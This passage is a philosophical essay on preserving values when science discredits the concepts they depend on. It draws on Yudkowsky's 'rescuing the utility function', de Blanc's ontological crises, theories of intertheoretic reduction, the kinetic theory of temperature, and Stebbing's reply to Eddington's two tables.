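# Rescuing a value by finding the successor of a discredited concept

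## What a scientific discovery can do to a value

"Rescuing the utility function" is a proposal in moral philosophy about what to do when a discovery discredits a concept that somebody's values depend on. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, and the main statement of the idea is *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website for explanatory essays. Roughly, he advises finding out what the old concept was tracking and continuing to care about that. Some would drop the value instead, and others deny that the discovery affected it. The dispute draws on older work in the philosophy of science about what happens to a theory's objects when a better theory replaces it.

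The problem arises because people value things under concepts, and a concept comes with beliefs that may be false. Arbital's example is an imaginary species that wants the world to be warm and thinks of warmth as a simple quality that hot things have. Its physicists then discover that hot things are made of moving particles, none of which is itself warm. Humans can face the same problem with free choice. A citizen thinks that wrongdoers deserve punishment because they chose freely, and by "freely" she means that nothing earlier settled the choice. She then comes to believe that every choice has causes going back to before the chooser's birth. Similarly, a believer may take "good" to mean "commanded by God" and then stop believing in God. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion has taken place, uses loss of faith as its clear human example, because the person's goals came from one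 view of life and may make no sense under the next.

These people have learned something about what the world contains, not that warmth, responsibility or goodness is a bad thing to want. Because of that discovery, each value seems to have lost its object. The cases differ greatly in whether a replacement is available. Physicists can offer the warmth-lovers something that behaves very much as warmth was supposed to. The believer has no comparable replacement at hand, and philosophers have argued for centuries over whether the citizen has one.

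A *terminal value* is something that an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Most people want money for what it buys, but they want their friends to be happy for its own sake. A convincing illusion would not satisfy them because, as Arbital puts it, they want the friends to be happy in the outside world. Discoveries about the outside world can therefore create problems for such a value.

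A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The agent chooses between gambles by comparing the probability-weighted averages of those numbers. Arbital defines a utility function as coherent preferences over probabilistic outcomes, and says that humans do not have one, since psychologists can find people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A person's "utility function" is therefore shorthand for her values after some inconsistencies have been removed.

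Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) shows how a discovery can make a utility function unusable. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and things that its model of the world allows for. The agent's utility function, U, assigns a number to each state in its old ontology, O₀. If the agent finds that a different ontology, O₁, predicts better and switches to it, U no longer applies, because no state of O₁ is among its inputs. De Blanc's example is an agent that starts out with classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region of space at a given temperature, defined through the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The agent can now predict the results of its actions better than before but cannot tell which results it wants. An agent is in an *ontological crisis* when its goals are stated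 in terms that its new model lacks, whether or not it feels anguish.

A *successor concept* is a concept in the new theory that someone proposes to use in the old concept's role. The proposal can be bad, and there can be rival proposals.

### From reduction to elimination

When nineteenth-century physicists came to understand light as electromagnetic radiation, they gave up many beliefs about it, but nobody concluded that light did not exist. By contrast, nothing in the modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit, so doctors who accepted that account stopped believing in demons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* uses both examples to illustrate Steven Savitt's 1974 distinction between two kinds of theory change: *reduction*, which keeps an old concept by identifying its object with something in the new theory, and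 *elimination*, which concludes that the concept never had an object. Hard determinists such as Holbach are eliminativists about free will in this sense, because they denied that anything in human psychology matches the common notion of freedom.

Ernest Nagel gave reduction its classic definition, most fully in a book of 1961. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, he required two things. The laws of the old theory must follow logically from the laws of the new one together with auxiliary assumptions. And where the old theory uses a word that the new one lacks, a *bridge law* must connect the two vocabularies. Schematically:

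new theory + bridge laws + auxiliary assumptions ⟹ old theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* reports that Nagel allowed that a bridge law might record a connection of meaning, a deliberate stipulation or an empirical fact. The difference matters when a value depends on the bridge law. If it is an empirical fact that warmth is molecular motion, people who value warmth have learned what the thing they value is, whereas a stipulation would mean they have decided to call something else "warmth".

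The definition has a problem because most superseded theories are false, and a falsehood cannot be deduced from truths. Galileo held that a body falling near the earth accelerates at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, the acceleration depends on the distance to the earth's centre, so gravity ten kilometres up is about 0.3 per cent weaker than at the ground. The two contradict each other, so Newton's theory cannot entail Galileo's law, although Nagel had treated the pair as a model case. He later answered that the auxiliary assumptions could include approximations.

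Under Kenneth Schaffner's 1967 amendment, we derive a corrected version of the old theory from the new one, instead of the old theory itself. The corrected version has to predict better than the original in almost all cases, explain why the original went wrong and why it still worked as well as it did, and remain closely analogous to it. Schaffner doesn't specify how close the analogy must be, but whether we keep or discard the old theory's entities depends on it.

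Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who hoped to bring psychology within neuroscience, built their account around this question of degree. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), Paul Churchland argued that scientists derive an image of the old theory within the new one, using the new theory's vocabulary. Bridge laws are drawn up after the derivation and play no part in it. They list which new term stands in for which old term, and such a list can exist even if the old term applied to nothing. One may conclude from the reduction that the old property *is* the new one only if the match is smooth, meaning that most of the old principles have close analogues and the derivation needs no wildly false assumptions.

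The result is a range with no natural break. Churchland and Churchland, in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, put light at the smooth end. At the other end they put phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were once thought to give off, and the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy. Newtonian mass belongs somewhere in the middle. For Newton a body simply has a mass, whereas in special relativity, as the Churchlands read it, a body has a mass only relative to a frame of reference. (Many physicists now reserve "mass" for a quantity that is the same in every frame, which would make this case smoother than the Churchlands allow.)

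In *Collapse of the New Wave*, Ronald Endicott objected to Paul Churchland's remark that reduction may be "smooth, or bumpy, or anywhere in between". He argued that the bumpy cases are mere replacements, while the smooth ones are Nagel's reductions in new terminology. He may well be right about the word "reduction", but his objection relies on the difference between bumpy and smooth as much as the Churchlands' theory does, so it doesn't challenge the idea that cases range from smooth to bumpy.

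While the science is unfinished, we often don't know what will become of a given concept. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, predicted that beliefs and desires would be discarded, as the crystal spheres were, because the everyday psychology that mentions them is too defective for neuroscience to absorb. Defenders of the identity theory expect beliefs and desires to survive, with each mental state turning out to be a brain state. If Churchland is right, the problem is unusually broad, because "wanting" is itself one of the discredited concepts.

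Even a finished science might not settle where reduction stops. Patricia Churchland (1982), in *Mind-brain reduction*, compared the search for the point at which identity claims become legitimate to "clawing at the air". She observed that scientists' decisions to keep an old term also reflect habit, the wish for publicity and the hunt for grants. She did not think this mattered much, since what counts in science is whether the new theory is better. It matters more to an agent that valued the old entity, because the agent has to decide whether anything it wanted is still there. But if the hunt for grants can influence whether scientists keep the term, their decision seems a poor basis for the agent's value.

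### The temperature of a gas

Nearly everyone in this literature uses the same example of a smooth reduction, so it is worth working through. Put N molecules of mass m into a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule moving at speed vₓ towards one wall bounces off it, crosses the box and returns after a time 2L/vₓ. Each bounce gives the wall momentum 2mvₓ, which makes an average force of mvₓ²/L. Add up the forces from all the molecules, divide by the area of the wall, and the pressure P comes to Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V, where V is the volume and the angle brackets mark an average. The molecules favour no direction, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, the average squared speed overall. Hence

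PV = (2/3)N × ½m⟨v²⟩

Nothing in this derivation mentions temperature. But experimenters already had a law for gases, which in modern notation reads

PV = NkT

where T is the temperature measured from absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The left-hand sides are the same, and setting the right-hand sides equal gives

½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT

In an ideal gas, the mean kinetic energy of a molecule's motion through space is (3/2)kT. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule with that energy travels at a little over 500 metres per second. Solving the equation for T gives T = m⟨v²⟩/3k, which is Paul Churchland's example of a bridge law.

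The case for saying that temperature *is* mean kinetic energy rests on how much the identity explains, since a mere coincidence of two formulas would not justify the claim. Heating a sealed can raises the pressure because faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often. When a hot gas mixes with a cold one, they settle at a common temperature because collisions on average pass energy from the more energetic molecules to the less energetic. Churchland and Churchland report that mean kinetic energy turned out to have every causal property that the older theory had ascribed to temperature. A separate quality of hotness in the gas would therefore have no causal role.

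The identity concerns temperature, not heat. Heat, in physics, is energy passing from a hotter body to a colder one because of the difference in temperature. A thimble of water and a bathful can both be at 40 °C, but the bath gives up far more energy as it cools. Philosophers often confuse the two concepts. Churchland and Churchland, a few pages after getting the distinction right, give "Heat is identical with mean molecular kinetic energy" as a typical identity claim, and Arbital likewise describes heat as disordered kinetic energy. Arbital's general point still holds, since it requires only some familiar thing that consists of moving particles. But the difference would matter to the warmth-loving species. The gas at the top of the atmosphere is extremely hot but too thin to warm anyone, while a cold ocean holds an enormous amount of thermal energy. A utility function over temperature would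 rank the gas and the ocean very differently from one over thermal energy.

The identity also has a narrow range. It holds for an ideal gas in equilibrium, leaving out the motion of the gas as a whole, since a cold gas does not become hot by travelling in an aeroplane. Solids, liquids and even the radiation inside an empty oven also have temperatures, and the radiation has no molecules whose energy could be averaged. Lawrence Sklar, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concluded that different systems realize temperature in different ways and that this is a problem for Nagel's kind of reduction. The philosopher Paul Needham denies that even the temperature of a gas reduces to average molecular kinetic energy, once one writes all the necessary conditions into the reducing theory. According to Patricia Churchland, entropy, a closely related concept in the same theory, has no single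 counterpart among the molecules. Temperature is still a very good case of reduction, but it reduces less neatly than its reputation suggests, and the concepts that people build their lives around are unlikely to reduce more neatly.

### Three questions that come apart

When someone announces that there is really no such thing as warmth, or free will, or goodness, at least three questions are in play:

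1. Does the old thing exist?
2. What did the old word refer to, if anything?
3. What should the agent care about now?

The first two are hard to tell apart. Temperature exists if the word "temperature" referred to mean kinetic energy all along, but not if it could only ever have referred to a simple quality of hotness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early eliminativists about the mind wavered on this point, sometimes claiming that there are no mental states, only brain states, and sometimes that there are mental states and they are brain states. William Lycan and George Pappas insisted in 1972 that one cannot hold both views. W. V. O. Quine had already suggested that the two claims do not really differ. David Lewis's rule of thumb was that a term fails to refer when nothing comes close to filling the role that common opinion gives it.

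The third question is of a different kind, as weeds show. Botanists have no use for the category because it groups unrelated plants by what gardeners dislike. But weeds still exist, and gardeners reasonably still want to be rid of them. So science can drop a concept without disturbing the value attached to it. A value can also be lost when its concept survives. One of the warmth-lovers might accept that "warmth" referred to molecular motion all along and find that he no longer cares about it, because he was charmed by the simple quality. A former believer, by contrast, might accept that no God ever commanded kindness and still care about kindness as much as before. Neither is mistaken about physics or theology, but the parties to this dispute disagree about whether either has made some other mistake.

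Advocates of *rescue* hold that whatever the old concept turns out to have been tracking should, by default, take its place in the agent's values. *Rewinding* is a variant for cases like the believer's, where an explicit moral theory rests on a factual mistake. The agent drops the theory and rescues the feelings that came before it. Others think that nothing needs rescuing, because the value never depended on the part of the concept that proved false. Defenders of *abandonment* reply that if nothing in the world corresponds to the concept, the honest course is to stop valuing it. De Blanc, writing about artificial agents, treats the problem as a computation. The agent works out how states of the new model correspond to states of the old one and transfers its utilities accordingly.

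## The case for rescuing the value

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that when X turns out to be composed of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. This is a recommendation, not a prediction that people will keep their values after such a discovery (some plainly don't) or a claim that physics obliges them to. It also allows exceptions. If the old concept had lumped together the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper, for instance, someone might sensibly change her mind about one of them. But she would need a reason of that kind, because learning what a thing consists of is not in itself a reason to care about it less.

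Yudkowsky models the principle on the old rule that scientific theories must "save the phenomena". Heliocentric astronomy, for example, has to explain why the sun appears to rise and set each day. A new theory may make surprising predictions about things nobody has observed yet, but it has to reproduce existing observations. In the moral version, new theories about what things are made of should leave people's preferences unchanged. Someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter before physicists explained heat should still prefer it afterwards. The analogy makes the principle clear but gives little reason to accept it. A theory that contradicts the observations is false, but people can stop liking summer after learning some physics without believing anything false.

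The idea grew out of posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* responds to Keats's complaint that science had unwoven the rainbow and emptied the mines of gnomes. Yudkowsky replied that optics had explained the rainbow, which is still there, while science had explained the gnomes away. His posts on quantum mechanics that year used the novelist Greg Egan's line "it all adds up to normality" as a constraint on any account of physics. These posts made claims about what exists and what to expect. The Arbital article, which is undated but probably from the mid-2010s, when Arbital was active, extends those claims to what people should value.

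### What "there is no heat" means

Suppose the physicists of the warmth-loving species first propose their theory of heat as a conjecture. A warmth-lover pictures a crowd of rushing particles, notices that the picture doesn't feel warm however fast they go, and rejects the theory. When the evidence later forces him to accept it, he may despair, thinking that the universe contains no heat, only particles that have no temperature, and that the warmth he felt in a hot bath was an illusion. Yudkowsky recommends concluding instead that the heat is in the water, as it always was, and consists of moving particles. The warmth-lover then still has the heat he valued, rather than a substitute for it.

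Yudkowsky also explains why despair is tempting. Human minds have a built-in picture of the world in which warmth and colour are simple qualities. Emotions attach automatically to that picture, but not to the ones people later learn from physics. So when the warmth-lover imagines particles and feels nothing, he learns which mental images his emotions respond to, not whether the water is warm. He can't rewire his emotions, but he can make a rule of imagining warmth whenever he imagines fast-moving particles. Yudkowsky says this wouldn't be self-deception, because warmth really is present where particles move that way.

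The central step in the argument is that someone who says "there is really no such thing as heat" after the discovery may agree with the rescuer about every particle and every thermometer reading. According to Yudkowsky, the two disagree about value. The speaker means that heat could have been worth wanting only if it were basic to physics, or that people shouldn't have warm feelings about a universe like this one. Those opinions may be defensible, but they aren't findings of physics.

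The notation of utility functions makes the point more exact. Let U(T) be the number that the warmth-lover gives to a world at temperature T. When he formed this preference, he took heat to be a basic quality in every world he considered. He now learns that temperature depends on the motions of the particles, x, through some function g, so that T = g(x). One way to extend his preference to the new physics is

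V(x) = U(g(x))

This is the step by which de Blanc makes the utility of his temperature-regulating agent depend on the movement of atoms. The despairing warmth-lover in effect adopts a different rule,

V(x) = 0 for every x

on the ground that none of these worlds contains basic heat. Both rules are compatible with everything he preferred before, because his earlier preferences all concerned worlds in which heat was basic. They can't tell him which rule to adopt, and physics supplies only g. He has to make a further judgement about value, as Yudkowsky says.

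However, this diagnosis doesn't fit every denial. "There are no demons" is an ordinary factual claim, not a disguised value judgement about how people should feel. The diagnosis works for heat because both parties already accept that moving particles do what heat was supposed to do. Someone who says there is no free will is usually making a factual claim too, right or wrong, that nothing in the world does what free will was supposed to do.

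Yudkowsky adds that people have no right to expect the lowest level of the universe to match their inborn picture of it. A match would have been an extraordinary coincidence, so anyone who can value only what is basic to physics was almost certain to be disappointed, whatever physicists found. This is a good reason to think it strange to demand that valued things be basic to physics, but it doesn't prove the demand mistaken. People do want things the world was never likely to provide, and nobody thinks an ordinary lifespan satisfies a wish for immortality just because immortality was always unlikely.

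Heat is also an unusually easy case, which Yudkowsky says is why he chose it. The easiest case is a sock. Nobody worries that there are "really" no socks, only woven threads, because anyone can see that the threads make up the sock. Heat takes more effort, but one can still picture fast particles jostling slow ones, or shaking apart the bonds in an ice cube. If the connection were too complicated to picture, the instruction to feel warmly about particles would seem arbitrary, and following it would seem like fooling oneself. Yudkowsky maintains that the argument would be just as good. He is right that an identity can hold whether or not anyone can visualise it. But the argument about heat is persuasive largely because we can picture the connection, and we can't do that for the values he really has in mind: moral responsibility, happiness, rightness, and the idea of helping people by giving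 them what they want when their wants conflict.

For some of these he can't yet give the lower-level description, and he advises people not to panic in the meantime. He thinks free will may be impossible to define coherently, and there he recommends that we "map the emotion as best we can" onto a coherent universe. He gives the example of a person who believed that the sun circled the earth. She was wrong, but it would be silly for her to conclude that there was no sun, and she should attach her feelings about it to the enormous ball of fusing gas. This advice goes further than the claim he started with. "X is composed of Y" implies that X exists, but the advice applies even when nothing quite fits the old concept. An argument about warmth doesn't establish it, because in that case the fit is close.

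### Three agents

Since physics can't settle what the warmth-lover should value, one might hope that consistency could. Yudkowsky shows that it can't by describing three agents:

1. A confused agent loves warmth, has learned the physics, and doesn't know what to make of the two together. It wants to resolve the tension.
2. An agent that has erased every feeling about warmth. It doesn't value warmth and doesn't want to.
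3. An agent that feels about disordered kinetic energy what the confused agent felt about warmth.

The eraser and the physical heat-lover are both *reflectively consistent*, meaning neither wants to change its own values. The confused agent could become consistent by turning into either of them, so its wish for consistency gives it no reason to prefer one over the other. Yudkowsky accepts that, as a result, no argument of his will persuade an agent that has already erased the value, just as no argument could get a human to value paperclips for their own sake. The physical heat-lover is likewise unmoved by advice to discard the value.

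He therefore addresses his argument to the confused agent, in practice a human. He appeals to what she already finds sensible before she has adopted any rules for handling discoveries. He thinks she won't find it sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. An agent with that function is indifferent between all outcomes, because every gamble has an average value of zero.

How much this argument should move someone inclined to abandon a value depends on her reason. Suppose she thinks warmth has lost its value because it turned out to consist of parts. Her friends consist of parts too, and so does whatever goes on in them when they are happy. To be consistent, she has to stop caring about them as well. She almost certainly doesn't want to, so she should reject that reason. The argument is strong against her, and it doesn't assume that values deserve rescuing.

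But most people who favour abandonment are more selective. A hard determinist may stop believing that anyone deserves punishment and still love his children. He has removed only one term from his utility function. He rejects desert because he thinks it requires an independence from earlier causes that no choice has, not because choices have parts. Nothing he believes leads to total indifference, so that prospect gives him no reason to reconsider.

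The confused person's intuitions also support both rescuing and abandoning a value. She is unwilling to settle for an illusion of happy friends, and someone who insists on the real thing may also refuse to go on honouring an imitation of free choice. She may also have independent reasons to welcome the loss. A citizen who used to want wrongdoers to suffer, for example, may be relieved that she no longer has to want this. So the argument establishes a presumption in favour of rescue, which is very hard to resist for a value like warmth, which has a close successor and which nobody has any other reason to drop, but is weaker for the wish to see people punished.

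Humans can't edit their own minds, and Yudkowsky thinks this may be lucky. A person who decides that warmth is worthless is confused and has erasing that value as her ideal, but she still feels the pull of a warm day and can still "snap out of it". The same is true of someone whose ideal is to value molecular motion, so this inability protects people from hasty rescues as well as from hasty abandonment.

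### Had you always known

On Yudkowsky's account, a good rescue removes the tension between an emotion and the facts as simply as possible. He describes a similar experience in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, where coming to see a mind as a physical process felt like "strained cognitive tensions relaxing into unforced simplicity". Such relief is weak evidence, though, because people who convert to false doctrines also report it.

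To help find such resolutions, he suggests imagining what you would value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had ever suggested you should panic about it. A child who has the usual feelings about warmth, learns early that heat is the motion of particles, and never meets anyone who grieves over this will probably grow up valuing heat as particle motion. Similarly, a good account of moral responsibility should look like something that a person raised on deterministic physics would take for granted.

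Imagining a child who has always known the facts is an unreliable test, because an upbringing can lead a child to take nearly anything for granted. Someone could grow up knowing all of physics in a slaveholding society and see nothing wrong with slavery. The test can also count against rescuing a value. People who have always known that lightning is an electrical discharge rarely revere it as worshippers of Zeus did. Nor is the test neutral, since the imagined child never hears anyone say that the facts are upsetting but may hear many people say that they are fine.

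The test is better at finding where a particular distress comes from. Suppose two people like warmth equally and believe the same physics, but one learned it at five and the other at fifty. If only the second despairs, the physics alone can't make despair appropriate, because both believe it. His despair comes from having had to change his mind, and he has reason to distrust it. This comparison only works for an emotion that doesn't depend on the discredited belief. A liking for warmth qualifies, because infants have it before they have any theory of heat. Reverence for lightning came from believing in Zeus, so a child raised without that belief has no reverence that needs a new object.

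### Rewinding

Some values depend on a discredited belief in this way, and moving them onto the nearest thing in the new theory can give silly results. Before the kinetic theory of heat was accepted, many physicists thought that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. Someone who loved warmth might have believed this and concluded that caloric was what made warmth good. If, after physicists dropped caloric, he looked for whatever in the modern world most resembles an invisible fluid flowing between bodies, he might end up valuing electricity.

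Yudkowsky's solution is to retrace the steps. The warmth-lover began with a wordless good feeling about warmth. He then believed a false model of its cause, reacted emotionally to the model, and built an explicit moral theory on that reaction. He can drop everything after the first step, which Yudkowsky calls "not rescuing the garden path", and attach the original feeling to molecular motion.

His claim that the later steps are mistaken relies on *extrapolated volition*, roughly what a person would want if she knew and understood more. Yudkowsky (2004) presented a version of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the objective for a friendly artificial intelligence. An undated companion to the rescue article, *normative extrapolated volition*, treats it as a theory of what "right" means. In its simplest example, a friend asks for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade.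 You bring her the lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew what you know. Extrapolating also means imagining that a person has considered more arguments, understands herself better, and perhaps has more self-control. With full knowledge, the warmth-lover would never have believed in caloric, so he would never have come to value it.

The serious application is to a believer who equated goodness with God's commands and has lost her faith. Yudkowsky gives her three options. She can lament the gap that God's absence leaves in the universe. She can keep the theory and look for the closest thing to a God to issue the commands. Or she can drop the theory, return to the feelings she had before she adopted it, and work out how they apply to a world without God. She could adopt any of the three without later wanting to leave it, so again she can't choose between them on consistency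 alone. Yudkowsky expects the third to appeal to her most. A feeling such as sympathy for someone in pain needs almost no change to fit a world without God, while a theory that depends on God needs a great deal.

Rewinding requires an earlier stage to go back to, and some minds might not have one. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who by nature feel that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right, and who also feel that she knows everything. One day an alien begins to suspect that she doesn't. It can't recover the feelings it had before it believed in her authority, because it was born with that feeling. It might decide to accept commands from queens who know a great deal, or it might try to build a queen who knows as much as possible. (Yudkowsky thinks the aliens would more likely just ask the Hive Queen what to do.)

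The contrast between the believer and the alien depends on a sharp line between feelings people are born with and theories they adopt later. In humans the line is blurred. A girl raised in a devout family may feel guilt as God's displeasure years before she could state a theory of ethics. That feeling is neither innate nor an explicit theory. If she goes back to before she had it, she may be left with a toddler's emotions, but if she keeps it, she still has a feeling that presupposes God. In his instructions, Yudkowsky doesn't specify how far back she should go.

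### Alice and her property

He says more about moral theories that don't rest on a factual mistake. Alice believes in private property. She has an ordinary human sense of ownership and of deserving a reward for effort, and her libertarian parents told her, truthfully, how much worse East Germany's economy did than West Germany's. From this she developed the theory that ownership can pass from one person to another only by consent, and that breaking this rule violates the principle of just rewards. Then she realises that property is made of atoms, and that even her own body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with an atmosphere that belongs to everyone. She wonders whether anyone can own an atom.

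Alice could conclude that her feelings about ownership and desert aren't about anything real and give them up. She could go back to those feelings and work out from scratch what they imply. Or she could keep the theory and say that people can own atoms, that she owns a changing collection of carbon atoms, and that the exchange of atoms with the atmosphere doesn't matter. Yudkowsky sees no clear reason for her to go back. As far as she can tell, her reasoning never relied on a false belief about the world, and she can apply the whole theory to a universe of particles without breaking any of its internal connections. He also notes that the theory has already influenced her present intuitions, which makes it harder for her to use them as an independent check.

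He leaves open what should happen to explicit moral theories in general. One could preserve them wherever doing so doesn't require an enormous stretch, treat with suspicion those that came from fragile reasoning, or discard them all and work only from *pretheoretic* intuitions, which people have before they adopt any theory. Alice's case shows why the second policy is useful: true facts about two economies can lead to a poor inference about ethics, and checking only for factual errors would miss it.

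Two arguments favour preserving the value. First, a rescue is supposed to leave most moral views as they were. If Alice stops believing that rightness is an irreducible property, she need not discard her views about ownership just because she stated them using the word "should". Second, if an adviser tried to help Alice by discarding a theory she cherished, without finding any factual flaw in it, she would hardly regard that as help.

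On the other side, Yudkowsky observes that humans are very bad at constructing moral theories. He thinks most of today's explicit theories are incoherent, evil or both, and that people often choose principles by how strongly those principles express support for a favoured group. A procedure that tried to respect all these theories might never reach a coherent result.

The most troubling possibility is that good principles grew from false beliefs. The idea that all sapient beings should have rights developed over a long history and is not innate. Yudkowsky points out that Christian theology seems to have helped produce explicit opposition to slavery. If there is no God who created all souls equal, a strict policy of rewinding past factual mistakes might also remove that opposition. He compares this to throwing away our brains and hoping that natural selection would produce equally good emotions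 again.

Two tests that give the same result for caloric and divine command may give different results for equal rights. The first is whether a theory's history includes a false factual belief. The second is how much the theory must change to do without that belief. Equal rights may fail the first test, but they do well on the second, since a person who stops believing in souls can still oppose slavery because of what it does to the enslaved. The second test seems the better one, because how somebody came to a principle matters much less than whether she would still have grounds for it after correcting the mistake. On this view, the divine-command theorist should rewind because her theory has no support without God.

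Yudkowsky also considers deciding after seeing the results. Starting again from raw emotions might produce something selfish and angry, while preserving everyone's theories might produce a jumble of claims about who is going to Hell. Nobody can currently predict this, so he suggests letting one person look at both outcomes and choose whichever doesn't make her recoil. But he notes that an ancient Greek might have recoiled from a future in which people saw no glory in dying in battle, and most people today would say those people were right.

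### Rescuing "should"

The case for rescuing values is a claim about what people should do, and "should" is on Yudkowsky's list of concepts that need rescuing. "Utility function" also needs rescuing, since humans don't strictly have one. A critic can therefore call the argument circular. Yudkowsky answers that one could equally call it self-consistent. A confused person starts with a rough, unexamined notion of what she should do, and uses it to decide that she should repair ideas like "should" and "better" rather than throw them out. After repairing them, she judges that decision by her improved notion and still approves of it.

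The case for rescuing "should" is self-consistent, but so is the position of someone who has discarded "should" altogether, since she doesn't believe that discarding it was a mistake. The case therefore depends on its first step, which uses the unexamined notion and has the same strength and limits as the appeal to the confused warmth-lover. The rescuer does have one advantage. A person who urges others to give up "should" contradicts herself, because she is telling them what they should do. She can avoid the contradiction by giving it up without urging others to, but then she offers them no reason to do the same.

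The repair proposed in *normative extrapolated volition* starts from features that rightness seems to have. People can be wrong about what is right, a division of a pie can be unfair even if nobody notices, and a pill that made murder seem fine wouldn't make it fine. The number of apples on a table has the same features, since people can miscount them and no pill will change how many there are. Yet that number is the output of a function that takes the apples as its input, not an invisible tag on each apple. On this proposal, rightness is the output of a much more complicated function, which a person's mind computes imperfectly and which includes the arguments that would validly change her mind.

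G. E. Moore's open-question argument is an old objection to proposals like this. If "good" meant "what I would want after extrapolation", it would be pointless to ask whether what I would want after extrapolation is good, and it doesn't seem pointless. The reply is that the identity need not be obvious and may take a lot of thought to recognise. Similarly, people could understand the word "temperature" and still wonder whether temperature had anything to do with molecules.

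Many people feel that a valid moral argument should be able to persuade anyone who understands it, but the repaired concept of rightness doesn't keep this feature. Yudkowsky calls this intuition *moral internalism*, although philosophers generally use the term for a weaker claim about the motives of people who make moral judgements. An agent that wanted only paperclips could follow every argument against murder without error and still not care. The companion article therefore gives up the intuition, arguing that the only way to keep it is to say that no moral argument is valid.

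Some philosophers think this kind of rescue gives up something central. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes their view that normative facts are "their own thing" and that naturalists are missing something deep. They think a function that describes what we would approve of leaves open whether we ought to do it. Yudkowsky replies that people don't start out demanding irreducible normative facts. A hunter-gatherer who has never discussed ethics has no commitment about whether his feeling of rightness corresponds to an irreducible property, and someone who grew up thinking that it corresponded to a complicated function would find that natural and not at all disappointing.

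He gives no evidence about hunter-gatherers, and his reply is hard to reconcile with his own remark that many people seem to feel instinctively that rightness is an irreducible property. He needs this instinct to explain why the discovery is upsetting, and he needs it to be shallow to say that nothing important is lost. The instinct could be shallow and still make the discovery upsetting. But if ordinary moral feeling involved no commitment to irreducible rightness, the discovery that no such property exists contradicted only a philosophical theory about that feeling, and it is unclear what needed rescuing.

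## The view that nothing needs rescuing

Some philosophers would extend that doubt to most of the other cases. They think that ordinary concepts such as solidity and free choice never included the theory that scientists refuted, so the discovery changes neither the concept nor the value. They would give a man who loves warmth much the same advice as Yudkowsky does, to go on enjoying his bath. But Yudkowsky thinks the man must first attach his feeling to moving particles, while these philosophers think he doesn't need to change anything.

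### Eddington's tables

The astronomer Arthur Eddington opened *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928) by saying that he was sitting down to write at two tables. One was the familiar piece of furniture. The other, his "scientific table", was mostly emptiness, and the electric charges rushing about in it had a combined bulk of less than a billionth of the table's. He meant this literally. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that, by the same physics, a floorboard has no solidity, and stepping on it is like stepping on a swarm of flies that keep knocking the walker back up.

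Susan Stebbing, a logician and one of the leading British philosophers between the wars, replied in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Susan Stebbing* (2017), she argued that "solid" just means having properties such as those of a plank. A plank without solidity is therefore a contradiction, and no physicist could have discovered one. Janssen-Lauret (2023) points out that Stebbing thought we have to accept that a solid table is mostly empty space at the subatomic level, however odd that sounds. But she rejected the inference from "mostly empty" to "not solid". She also thought it absurd to ask how Eddington's two tables are related, because there is only one table.

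Eddington went on to argue that people's own perceptions impose the order they find in nature, and that modern physics leaves room for spiritual and even divine realities. Stebbing suspected that his readers accepted these conclusions because he had first made them doubt that the floor is solid.

Eddington answered Stebbing in November 1938 in a talk to a Cambridge philosophy club. He never published the talk, but *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist* reconstructs it from the club's minutes. Stebbing had written that physicists have never been concerned with chairs. Eddington replied that London's transport board had consulted physicists when it wanted better bus seats. He was right, but the example supports Stebbing's main argument more than his own. If physicists study the same seat that passengers sit on, their account of its fine structure can hardly show that it lacks the firmness passengers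 feel. By then Eddington had stopped talking of two worlds and spoke of two "stories" instead.

Stebbing's view is convincing for solidity. People want a floor to hold them up, and physicists have explained why it does. A child may be surprised to learn about atoms, because she had assumed that solid things are filled all the way through. But that was a belief about solid things, and it needn't have been part of what she meant by "solid", just as someone can believe that all swans are white without meaning "white" by "swan". It is hard, though, to say which beliefs are part of a concept and which are only about the things it applies to.

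### Teaching a word by pointing

Stebbing's reply is an early example of what philosophers later called the *paradigm-case argument*. A paradigm case is an example so clear that people use it to explain the word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments*, Norman Malcolm first set out the argument explicitly in 1942, and Antony Flew applied it to free will in the 1950s. Flew asked how anyone could teach the phrase "of his own free will" except by describing cases such as a man who, under no social pressure, marries the woman he wants to marry. He concluded that, since such cases give the phrase its meaning, no argument could show that nobody acts freely. Arguing otherwise would be like arguing that the metal cylinder that once defined the kilogram did not weigh a kilogram.

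Malcolm was thinking mainly of expressions that people can learn only from examples. A philosopher who denies that time exists has to understand "before" and "after", and Malcolm thought she could have learned those words only by encountering events that really came before or after others. "Free will" doesn't seem to be an expression of this kind, since one can try to define it and then ask whether anything fits the definition.

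Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, complained that Flew's reasoning would prove the existence of miracles, in which Flew did not believe. "Miracle" is a meaningful word, but it could have got its meaning from a definition or from stories. Flew later restated the argument so that it no longer relied on the word's being meaningful:

1. Men do sometimes marry the women they love without threats or pressure.
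2. Such marriages are paradigm cases of free action.

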